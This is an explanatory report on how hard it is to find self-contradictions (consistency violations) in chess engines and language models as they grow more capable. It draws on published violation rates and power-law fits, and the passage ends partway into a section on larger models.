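# How the cost of finding consistency violations changes as models grow more capable

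## What is a consistency violation, and what does it cost to find one?

A consistency violation is a set of answers from one model that cannot all be correct. Finding one shows that the model made an error, even to someone who doesn't know the right answer to any of the questions. Researchers look for these contradictions in chess programs, in language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) and in ordinary software, mostly where right answers are hard to obtain, disputed or beyond what people can work out. A better model makes fewer errors, so it probably contradicts itself less often, and finding a contradiction may take longer. It is still an open question how much longer, and whether the effort has to keep growing as models improve.

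### A forecast that adds up to 120%

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. In separate queries, a language model gives a probability of 0.5 that Donald Trump will be elected US president and 0.7 that someone else will. Exactly one of these things will happen, so the correct probabilities sum to 1, but the model's sum to 1.2. The errors in the two answers add up to 0.2, so we can tell before the election that at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more.

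We can't tell from the violation alone which answer is wrong. If Trump's true chance is 0.5, the first answer is right and the second is too high by 0.2. If his true chance is 0.3, the second is right and the first is too high by 0.2. If it is 0.9, the first is far too low and the second far too high.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this reasoning into a general form. Take a model f and some inputs x₁, …, xₙ, whose correct answers y₁, …, yₙ exist but may be unknown to everyone. A consistency check pairs a relation P among inputs with a relation Q among answers, such that whenever P holds for the inputs, Q holds for the correct answers. The model is consistent with respect to the check if, for all inputs,

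P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In the election case, P is "the second question is the negation of the first" and Q is "the two probabilities sum to 1". Suppose P holds but the model's answers violate Q. If every answer were correct, each f(xᵢ) would equal yᵢ and Q would hold, so at least one answer must be wrong. A single violation is enough to prove this, but the proof doesn't identify which answer is wrong.

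People must be able to verify P and Q even when they can't verify the answers. Many rules meet this requirement. A chess position and its mirror image with the colours swapped should get the same evaluation. A predicted men's 100-metre record for 2040 can't be slower than the one for 2028. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, must equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. A model that refuses a suspect bail shouldn't grant it if the suspect's criminal record were worse.

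Passing a check is a much weaker result than failing one. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question uses no information about the world, yet it passes the negation check perfectly, and also the paraphrase check, which asks the same question in different words. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its own answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they adjusted for, but they saw no reliable gain on other checks or in accuracy. Across the forecasters they tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the question set and the measure. They attribute part of this to better models being better at both, and a few individual checks showed no correlation or a negative one. A pass is therefore some statistical evidence that a forecaster is accurate, but it does not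 guarantee that any individual answer is correct.

Real models' answers also vary slightly from one query to the next, and a difference as small as 0.50 versus 0.51 doesn't discredit a forecaster, so testers set a threshold. Paleka and colleagues measure each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities in a simulated market. They count it as a violation if that profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly what answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a question and its negation would yield. By their formula, answers of 0.5 and 0.7 would yield about 0.043. The violation rate is the share of test inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the check fails by more than the threshold, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both the threshold and the distribution.

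### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers had the idea decades earlier. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right, but often there isn't a practical one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed testing without an oracle by building new test cases from old ones.

One example from Chen and his co-authors is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. Suppose it reports a distance of 34 from point c to point a, which is hard to confirm in a large network. If every link runs both ways, the distance from a to c must also be 34, and for any stop along the reported route, the distances from c to the stop and from the stop to a must add up to 34. In their example, a single faulty line of code produces a plausible answer to the original query, but the reversed query and the two legs together expose the fault. Chen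 and his co-authors were mostly interested in test cases that a program had apparently passed. Testers usually threw these away, but this method uses each one to create further tests.

Writing a rule saves effort because it only has to be done once. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that one rule can serve for any number of automatically generated tests, potentially millions, without labelled answers. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency checks are an instance of metamorphic testing. They added a focus on tasks whose correct answers are beyond human knowledge, not merely expensive to obtain.

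Overseers of superhuman systems want consistency checks because human judgment is a poor substitute for the correct answer once a system outperforms humans. Using another AI as the judge doesn't solve the problem, since someone then has to check that judge. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues that without an answer key, logical consistency is the only thing anyone can establish.

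### Random search and guided search

The cost of finding a violation depends on how the tester searches. In random search, the tester draws inputs from a fixed distribution and ignores earlier results, while in guided search, the tester chooses each new input based on earlier results or the model's internals.

Adaptive random testing is a mild form of guidance. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traces it back to 2001. Its basic version generates a handful of random candidates and runs the one farthest from every test that has already passed. The reasoning is that inputs which make a program fail tend to cluster, so the neighbours of a passing input will probably pass too. Spreading the tests out should help much less if the failures are isolated points.

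For chess, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions that produce the largest contradictions, then recombines and mutates them. For a model that judges human rights cases, they used the model's internals to identify which fact in a case carried the most weight, then reworded that fact instead of a random one. Both methods found more serious violations than random choice did.

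### Four measures of cost

If each test fails independently with probability p, the first failure arrives on test n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p, so random search takes an average of 1/p **queries per violation**. Software testers have long used this average, which they call the F-measure, and *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) gives the same formula for random selection with replacement.

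If p = 0.2%, finding a violation takes an average of 1/p = 1/0.002 = 500 tests. Half of all searches at this rate find one within 347 tests, but about 37% have still found none after 500. This rate is realistic. Fluri and colleagues measured it for one check on the chess program Leela Chess Zero, counting evaluation shifts of more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1 as violations.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on the threshold. On the same chess check, a threshold of 0.05 lowers the average to about 5 tests, and a threshold of 0.5 raises it to more than 3,000.

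A single test can also take several queries. The negation check needs two answers, and GPT-4's output varies even at its most predictable setting, so Fluri's group asked each question three times and took the median. That makes six queries per test. At a violation rate of 0.2%, finding one violation would take 500 such tests on average, or 3,000 queries.

Guided search has no such formula, because p no longer describes the inputs the tester tries. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) instead divides the number of tests a method needs to find its first failure by 1/p, the expected number for random search. A ratio below 1 means the method needs fewer tests than random search, though not necessarily less effort overall.

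**Computing per violation** counts the arithmetic behind the queries, plus whatever the search uses to choose inputs. It can diverge widely from the query count. If a new model uses ten times as much computing on each answer and has half the violation rate of the old one, queries per violation double, but computing per violation rises twentyfold. All the chess experiments of Fluri and colleagues took 73.5 days of running time on a single graphics processor, and their forecasting and bail experiments cost less than $2,000 in fees to OpenAI. Those are totals for experiments that found many violations, so each violation took far less time or money to find.

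Finding a violation takes human hours, because someone has to write the checks and often someone has to vet the results. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. According to Terragni, the group checked 937 of the reported violations by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine. The rest were false alarms, for example because a paraphrase had changed the meaning or because two different outputs were both acceptable. At that rate a person reads about 1.6 reports for every real violation, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce the time this takes.

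Older studies timed people searching for model errors by hand, but they used labelled answers and models that are now long obsolete. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), annotators needed about five tries and four minutes to write a question about an image that the model answered incorrectly. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote test sentences against a model over several rounds, and both the number of tries and the time per confirmed error increased in later rounds.

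**Cost as a fraction of training compute.** This measure divides the compute used in the search by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the target model, which puts small and large models on one scale. The fraction can fall while the absolute cost rises. If training compute grows tenfold from one model to the next and the search needs three times as much compute, the fraction falls to 30% of its earlier value. The absolute figure matters more to an outside tester on a fixed grant. A developer deciding how much of a project to set aside for testing would care more about the fraction.

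### What people expect to happen as models improve

Fluri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that as models become stronger, consistency bugs may become so rare that random sampling is infeasible in practice and only guided search can find them. They left open whether guided search would be enough, saying it was unclear whether anyone can detect the important inconsistencies efficiently. The expected number of random samples needed to find a violation is 1/p, where p is the violation rate, so it doubles each time the rate halves and grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

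Some recent evidence supports this. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then perform the task they chose. They looked for cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cycles were less common in more generally capable models. A cycle differs slightly from an error because a preference has no correct answer, but the rule a cycle breaks has the same form.

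Others expect contradictions to stay abundant. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) concludes that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence. As models in one family grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. This is weaker support than it seems, because the paper measures the share of a model's error that comes from random variation between attempts, and that share can rise while the random error itself falls. For example, if total error falls from 20 to 5 and the random share rises from 50% to 80%, random error falls from 10 to 4.

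*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct support. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but stayed consistent across logical rewordings for only 60.3% of them. A random search against that model would need two or three questions, on average, to find a violation.

Violations may also move to harder checks and stranger inputs as models improve. Fluri and colleagues found that strong violations of the negation check fell from 52.6% with GPT-3.5-turbo to 10.9% with GPT-4, while violations of Bayes' rule fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. They took this as a sign that more complex checks could keep working even if models improve drastically. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for preferences, which look orderly under a simple test for a trend and much less so under a strict one. If so,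 much of the effort shifts from running queries to having people invent new checks and think of new places to look.

Testers can't easily tell which of these expectations is correct from the data they usually collect. The violation rate on a check from 2023 would fall whether contradictions were disappearing or only moving to cases the check doesn't cover. Telling the two apart requires running new, harder checks on both old and new models.

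## Do chess engines contradict themselves less as they search deeper?

Chess engines are convenient for measuring how contradictions change with ability, because a tester can adjust how well an engine plays. Before it answers, an engine examines positions that could arise from the current one, called search nodes, and it plays better when it examines more of them. Fluri and colleagues could compare weaker and stronger settings of the same engine by raising only the node limit.

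They worked mainly with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Its neural network estimates how good a position is, and its search improves the estimate by looking at possible continuations. The estimate is a number from −1 to 1, where 1 is a win for the player to move, 0 is a draw and −1 is a loss. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a shift of 0.25 means the chance of winning changes by 12.5 percentage points.

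### Four checks on Leela

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can verify all four checks. The forced-move check uses positions with only one legal move, for example when a king is in check and has a single square to go to. Playing that move can't change who is winning, so the evaluations before and after it must agree. (Leela scores a position for whoever is to move, so "agree" here means equal with opposite signs.)

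The board-transformation check uses positions with no pawns and no castling, where rotating or reflecting the board leaves the game unchanged. Position mirroring swaps the two sides' set-ups and works on any position.

In the recommended-move check, the tester plays the move that the engine rates best and then has the engine evaluate the new position. If the move is best and the first evaluation was right, the two evaluations should nearly match. A small difference is legitimate because the outcome becomes less uncertain as the game goes on. The paper puts this difference at around 1/N when N half-moves (turns by one player) remain. With 20 half-moves left, that would be about 0.05, the lowest threshold in the results, so the counts at that threshold may include some differences that aren't errors.

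For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for board transformations they generated 200,000 at random, each with the same four pieces for both sides. They applied seven symmetries to each one and recorded the largest difference. Leela examined 400 nodes for every evaluation. The share of positions that failed each check was:

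| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

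Leela is consistent most of the time, but some of its failures are drastic. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move was played, that estimate dropped to 0%, because the move lets White force mate.

The number of positions that must be searched to find a violation depends heavily on the check. At a threshold of 0.25, random search on the same engine and the same kind of position needs about 500 positions per violation with recommended moves, 2,000 with forced moves and 10,000 with mirroring. Board transformations need only about 170 positions, but each test takes eight evaluations instead of two, so they need about 1,300 evaluations per violation, compared with 1,000 for recommended moves.

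### What eight times the search does

Fluri and colleagues then repeated the recommended-move check with node limits from 1 to 3,200. At one node, the engine does essentially no search and relies on the network's initial output.

| Search nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
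| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | < 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | < 0.01% |

Each increase in nodes lowers the violation rate at every threshold, until the rates are too small for the table to show. The paper says that search improves consistency, "but slowly". Increasing the nodes eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, reduces violations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

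On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line. That is the mark of a power law, in which the violation rate V depends on the number of nodes N as

V ≈ c · N^(−α).

The constant c sets the overall level, and the exponent α gives the speed of the decline. With α = 1, doubling the nodes halves the rate. With α = 0.5, halving the rate takes four times the nodes. Two points on the line are enough to work out the exponent:

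α = ln(V₁/V₂) / ln(N₂/N₁).

Large contradictions disappear faster than small ones as the engine searches more. Discrepancies above 0.25 fall from 0.2% at 400 nodes to 0.03% at 3,200, a factor of 6.7, so α = ln 6.7 / ln 8 ≈ 0.9. Those above 0.05 fall from 19.5% to 6.5%, a factor of 3, so α = ln 3 / ln 8 ≈ 0.5.

The exponent of 0.9 is imprecise because the published percentages are rounded. A printed 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and 0.03% anything from 0.025% to 0.035%. The true factor could therefore be as low as 4.3 or as high as 10, and the exponent anywhere from 0.7 to 1.1. Measuring from 100 nodes instead of 400 narrows the exponent to between about 0.74 and 0.89, because the same rounding matters less over a longer range. Rounding barely affects the exponent for the 0.05 threshold, but that exponent isn't constant. It is about 0.35 between 100 and 400 nodes and about 0.5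 between 400 and 3,200, so the line bends downwards and extending it to millions of nodes would be guesswork.

Other checks may behave differently. The paper reports rates for random pawnless positions at 1,600 nodes, a baseline for its genetic search. The rate of board-transformation failures above 0.25 was 0.4% there, compared with 0.6% at 400 nodes. Quadrupling the nodes therefore cut the rate by a third, which gives an exponent of roughly 0.3, though it could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.45 because the reported rates are rounded. It isn't entirely clear that the baseline covered all seven symmetries, because the genetic search used only the half-turn rotation. If the baseline also used only that rotation, a like-for-like comparison would show an even smaller decline.

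### From rates to search cost

On the recommended-move check at the 0.25 threshold, finding one violation takes an average of 500 positions at 400 nodes and about 3,300 (1/0.0003) at 3,200 nodes, a 6.7-fold increase.

Computing rises much more, because each query to the stronger setting also costs eight times as much. Every test takes two evaluations, one before the move and one after, so the totals are:

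- at 400 nodes: 500 × 2 × 400 = 400,000 nodes per violation
- at 3,200 nodes: 3,333 × 2 × 3,200 ≈ 21 million nodes per violation

An eightfold increase in search therefore raises the computing needed per violation about 53-fold. Because the published rates are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 34 to 80. If this experiment used the full 400,000 positions, the 0.03% rate corresponds to about 120 violations, which makes sampling error small by comparison.

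If the violation rate falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of nodes searched, computing per violation grows as N^(1+α). The 1 comes from running the engine being tested, and the α from its errors becoming rarer. With α = 0.9, each doubling of the nodes multiplies queries per violation by about 1.9 and computing per violation by about 3.7. For discrepancies above 0.05, where α is about 0.5, the full eightfold increase in nodes raises computing per violation 24-fold. Even if the violation rate didn't fall, computing per violation would rise eightfold.

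These results all come from one Leela network given more time per position, so the exponents measure the effect of longer search, not of better training or a larger network.

### Was Leela superhuman at these settings?

A chess player who read the paper objected that a few hundred nodes is very little search, and that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman with so few. The player estimated that Leela plays at around expert strength with a single node, and thought even 1,600 nodes might fall short of the best humans. If Leela was not superhuman at these settings, its violations would be weak evidence about superhuman systems. The player also ran one of the paper's mirrored examples on a home computer, and Leela identified the winning move in both versions after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds.

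The researchers cited ratings from Meloni (2021), *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which ran more than 110,000 games between engines with limits on the nodes used per move. Meloni anchored the results to an older engine whose rating came from a list that testers had calibrated on games between computers and people. On that scale, Leela is above 2200 with one node, enough to trouble a human master, and around 3000 with 100 nodes, higher than any human player. The researchers put it at about 3300 with 1,000 nodes. They added that, according to some of Leela's contributors, recent versions are probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes.

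After a private exchange with one of the researchers, the critic accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with between several hundred and 1,600 nodes, though probably not with one node. The exponents above use only settings of 100 nodes or more, so the doubt about one node doesn't affect them. Meloni's higher ratings are extrapolations, since no human plays at 3000, but they would have to be very inaccurate to change the conclusion.

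The critic is still right that at least one of the paper's striking failures goes away if Leela searches for a few more seconds. We'll see the same thing on a larger scale with another engine.

### Equal strength, unequal consistency

Stockfish, another superhuman engine, examines far more positions than Leela and evaluates each one more crudely. Until recently, it could evaluate positions with either a small neural network or an older formula that chess experts had written by hand. Fluri and colleagues ran the four checks on both methods.

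To compare them fairly, they adjusted the node limit of each version until it scored about half the points in at least 1,000 games against Leela at 400 nodes. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes to do this and the hand-written version about 4.1 million. (Another passage of the paper gives 1.4 million.) They then ran the hand-written version again with only 81,000 nodes, where it plays much worse than the neural one. These are the rates of discrepancies above 0.25:

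| Check | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Hand-written, about 4.1 million nodes | Hand-written, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Position mirroring | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced moves | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformations | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

When both versions play as well as Leela, the hand-written one is more consistent on all four checks at this threshold, usually by a factor of about three. At the two lowest thresholds, it does slightly worse on forced moves. Engines of equal strength can therefore differ considerably in how often they contradict themselves, so a tester can't predict from playing strength alone how much testing it will take to find a contradiction.

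The third column helps explain the difference. When the hand-written version searches only as many nodes as the neural one, it loses its advantage and becomes clearly worse on forced moves and board transformations. The paper takes this as slight evidence that the number of nodes matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation does. The first two rows seem to support this, since a much better player is no more consistent at the same node count. But the last two rows suggest that a better evaluation helps on some checks, by a factor of two on forced moves and more than three on board transformations.

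The same two columns also show how much the hand-written version gains from search. Searching about 50 times as many nodes cuts its violation rate on recommended moves from 4.4% to 1.6%. The exponent is about 0.26, or 0.36 if the correct node count is the lower figure of 1.4 million, compared with Leela's 0.9. On board transformations, the exponent is between 0.6 and 0.8. The computation needed to find each recommended-move violation rises about 140-fold using the higher node count and about 50-fold using the lower one, mostly because the engine searches more nodes.

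These rates can't be compared directly with Leela's. Leela evaluates a position as 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced mate, whereas Stockfish does so once a win or loss is likely enough, which makes the differences between its evaluations larger. The comparison also can't be repeated on a current release, because Stockfish has had no hand-written evaluation since version 16, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

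### Real games and deeper search

In separate work on software testing, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) checked Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. Their rules overlap with those above in covering flipping the board, swapping the colours and playing the engine's best move. They added a rule that replacing a player's piece with a stronger one shouldn't worsen that player's evaluation. Stockfish broke every rule often enough for them to conclude that their method identifies real issues in the engine.

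Martin, Khelladi and colleagues doubted this in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025). The original study had limited Stockfish to a search depth of 10 half-moves and tested it on positions that included random set-ups, endgames and mate puzzles. Four titled players told the replication team that a depth of 10 isn't enough for any purpose. One was used to a depth of 18 on a popular website, and others wanted 25 or 30.

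The team first reran the study under its original conditions and got closely matching results. It counted a pair of evaluations as a violation only if their difference exceeded both an absolute threshold, measured in hundredths of a pawn, and a threshold relative to the evaluations themselves. About 31% of pairs violated the colour-swap rule with strict thresholds, and about 10% with loose ones.

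Whether deeper search makes Stockfish more consistent depends on which positions are tested. The researchers expected it to lower the violation rates, but on the original positions it mostly didn't. At depths of 15 and 20, violations of the colour-swap rule rose by about 7 percentage points on average across the thresholds, and violations of the board-flip rule fell by only about 2. When the researchers kept only positions from real games, going from depth 10 to depth 20 lowered the colour-swap rate by nearly 8 points. On a new set of 21,000 positions from online games, Stockfish at depth 20 violated the board-flip rule 3.4% of the time on average, and its evaluations almost never differed by more than a third of a pawn.

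The next version, Stockfish 16, was also slightly more consistent at the same depth. On the original positions at depth 10, its failure rate was about 4 points lower for colour swaps and 1 point lower for board flips, a change that Martin and colleagues call negligible.

Consistency on individual positions doesn't improve smoothly with depth. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish's evaluations of the original and its mirror image agreed, within medium thresholds, at every depth from 12 to 19. At depth 20, it gave White a slight advantage of 0.66 pawns in the original, but gave the same side, now playing Black, a decisive advantage of 2.17 in the mirror image. The evaluations agreed again at depth 21, disagreed at 22 and 24, and agreed from 25 to 30. Testing this position only at depth 19 would have missed the inconsistency found at depth 20.

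To see whether such disagreements ever stop, the team ran Stockfish on 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, with no depth limit. In every position, they found a depth beyond which no violation occurred. Chess is finite, so an exhaustive search would eventually eliminate all violations, but notably, 15 minutes was enough here. Still, 200 positions is a small sample for rare events. At Leela's rate of 0.2%, it would contain fewer than one violation on average.

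This result is compatible with Leela's power law, in which violations become rarer but never run out. Suppose each position has a threshold, an amount of search after which its evaluations agree for good, and these thresholds vary widely. The violation rate at a given search setting then can't exceed the share of positions whose thresholds are above that setting. For example, 0.2% of positions might need more than 400 nodes and 0.03% more than 3,200. Every violation would eventually disappear with more search, but a tester who draws new positions could keep finding some at any fixed setting. How much work it takes to find violations depends on how many positions have very high thresholds, and a sample of 200 provides little information about that.

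Martin and colleagues also traced the cause of the discrepancies. Stockfish saves time by skipping lines of play that can't beat what it has already found, so the order in which it considers moves affects what it skips. Flipping the board changes that order. When they altered the code so that both versions of a position used the same order, 95% of the discrepancies in random positions at depth 10 disappeared, as did 64% of those in real games. They concluded that the discrepancies result from how engines search and are not a bug. A patch would slow the engine down without making it play better.

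This is persuasive as advice to Stockfish's programmers, but the violations are still real even though their cause is known. The team's claim that it found no realistic positions with discrepancies at large depths also needs some care. As depth rose from 10 to 20 in the online games, the median difference between mirrored evaluations fell, but the mean difference rose because a few very large differences remained. In about 0.4% of these positions, Stockfish found a forced mate on one board and missed it on the other. Giving both boards the same move order brought around 60% of these cases into close agreement. The team could not explain the rest, though most of those it checked by hand were positions that one side was already winning easily.

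## Do more capable language models contradict themselves less?

In a 2023 comparison by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on negation but only slightly more consistent on Bayes' rule. Random search found a strong negation violation about once every two tests with GPT-3.5-turbo and once every nine with GPT-4. On Bayes' rule, it needed fewer than two tests per strong violation with either model.

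Both models are now obsolete, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The two checks are also hard to compare, because Fluri's group scored each with its own formula and then scaled the scores from 0 to 1. A "strong" violation of one rule therefore isn't necessarily as serious as a "strong" violation of another, and some of the gap between GPT-4's 10.9% on negation and its 58.8% on Bayes' rule may come from the formulas.

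### Pricing every contradiction in the same unit

Paleka and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every check with what they call the arbitrage measure, the largest profit the trader can guarantee. The model's probabilities serve as prices, and the trader can move the price of an event from p₀ to p. The trader then receives ln(p/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) dollars if it doesn't. One of these amounts is always negative, so a single trade can lose money. But when the prices contradict each other, some combination of trades makes money whatever happens.

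Take the forecaster that gives Trump a probability of 0.5 and someone else 0.7. The trader does best by moving these prices to about 0.3956 and 0.6044, which add up to 1. The profit is then

- if Trump wins: ln(0.3956/0.5) + ln(0.3956/0.3) ≈ −0.234 + 0.277 = 0.043
- if someone else wins: ln(0.6044/0.5) + ln(0.6044/0.7) ≈ 0.190 − 0.147 = 0.043

For any answers a and b to a question and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

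V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero exactly when a + b = 1.

This measure treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do answers of 0.89 and 0.01, but the first pair yields a profit of about 0.010 and the second about 0.057. That seems right, because the second pair implies both an 11% chance and a 1% chance that the event won't happen.

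Paleka's group tested forecasters built on eight models, using questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended, and compared consistency with accuracy once the outcomes were known. Some consistency checks tracked accuracy much better than others. On questions from forecasting websites, forecasting error had a correlation of 0.92 with violations of a check on conditional probabilities and 0.60 with violations of the negation check. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation for negation was −0.36, meaning that better forecasters tended to violate negation more. A fall in negation violations is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved.

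Consistency, averaged over all ten checks, correlated somewhat more strongly with forecasting error (0.49 to 0.85) than the models' scores on a general-knowledge exam did (0.38 to 0.55).

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, still exceeded the 0.01 threshold on 58% of negation tests with the website questions and 52% with the news questions. For the check on conditional probabilities, the rates were 41% and 66%. Measured in the same unit, violations of the simpler negation rule were therefore easier to find on the website questions but harder to find on the news questions. This weakens the suggestion from 2023 that more complex checks will keep working after simple ones stop. Even on its best check, which tests whether an event is at least as probable as another event that implies it, o1-mini failed 18% to 27% of the time, so random search would need four to six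 tests per violation.

### Larger models in the same family

Models from different companies differ in far more than size. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of size by testing six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, had another model paraphrase them, and used two automatic filters to remove paraphrases that changed the meaning. People who checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed 92% to 98% of the time that both versions had the same meaning.

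The group graded each answer as correct or incorrect, with a third grade on factual questions for declining to answer. This is how often a model received at least two different grades for the same question:

| Qwen3 model | SimpleQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (facts) | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.2% | 41.1% | 47.6% | 27.1% |
| 1.7B | 47.2% | 39.2% | 31.7% | 21.5% |
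| 4B | 43.1% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 14.6% |
| 8B | 35.6% | 31.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| 14B | 38.5% | 26.0% | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| 32B | 35.5% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 12.3% |

Larger models are clearly more stable on the mathematical questions. (The rise at the end of the last column is about nine questions out of only 152.) On TruthfulQA the improvement is smaller and less regular. The smallest model appears by far the most stable on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, because it answered none of the original questions correctly and so had almost no right answers to lose.

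These rates differ from the violation rates in earlier sections because the grading requires an answer key. Two different wrong answers contradict each other but get the same grade, so the table misses some contradictions. It also counts some cases that aren't contradictions, such as a model that answers one wording and declines another. The mathematical columns don't have this second problem, so they are the better guide.

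On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a tester needs about two questions per unstable answer with the smallest model and six with the largest. The largest model has 53 times as many parameters, and its rate of unstable answers is 2.9 times lower. Fitting a power law, as we did for chess, gives an exponent of about 0.27, well below the 0.5 to 0.9 for recommended moves in Leela. Parameters aren't search nodes, so this only compares how fast contradictions become rarer as a developer uses more computing. The computing needed to find each unstable answer rises about 150-fold if both models write answers of similar length and the computing per word grows in proportion to the parameters.

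Faghih's group also ran each Qwen3 model with and without long reasoning, in which the model writes out many intermediate steps before answering. Averaged over the four benchmarks, reasoning made the models more accurate and more stable, but many answers still changed with the wording.

### Why weak models can look consistent

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* that among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent, while among larger models they were more consistent. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases, and counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option all six times. On average, models were consistent on 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The correlation between accuracy and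 consistency was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 among larger ones.

Lunardi's group suggests that very weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but says this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are also wrong most often. The group's accuracy figures suggest that some of the weakest models choose the same option number nearly every time. Six of them, from several developers, score within a percentage point of one another on every benchmark, always between 22% and 27%, which is about what guessing among four options would achieve. Unrelated models would hardly match so closely otherwise. The researchers kept the options in their original order, so a model that always picks option 1 would pass every paraphrase check and get about a quarter of the questions right.

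There is a more general reason to expect a reversal. Suppose a model answers each wording of a question correctly with probability a, independently of the other wordings. The chance that one of two wordings gets a right answer and the other a wrong one is

2a(1 − a).

This is 18% when a = 0.1, 50% when a = 0.5 and 18% again when a = 0.9. Real models consistently get some questions right and others wrong, so actual rates should be lower, but the rise and fall fits the evidence. Faghih's group compared models' accuracy on the original wording with how often they were right on every wording, and the gap was widest for models of middling accuracy.

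Whether violations become harder to find as models improve depends on how accurate the models are to begin with. Contradictions can become more common as a very weak model becomes mediocre, then rarer once it gets most questions right. As today's models improve, they will contradict themselves less on benchmarks that are already easy for them, but may still do so more on harder ones.

The correlation of 0.79 is tentative because the larger group contains fewer than ten models. Lunardi et al. also got a different result for reasoning. Consistency fell by about 7% when they had each model write out its reasoning five times and chose the answer by vote. The results may differ because Qwen3 has a built-in long reasoning mode, whereas only some of the models Lunardi et al. tested could reason reliably when prompted to.

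### When larger models do worse

Some logical checks seem to show larger models becoming less consistent. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested pre-trained models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to act as assistants. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "A golden retriever is a", and read off the probability it assigned to various next words, rather than asking it to state an answer.

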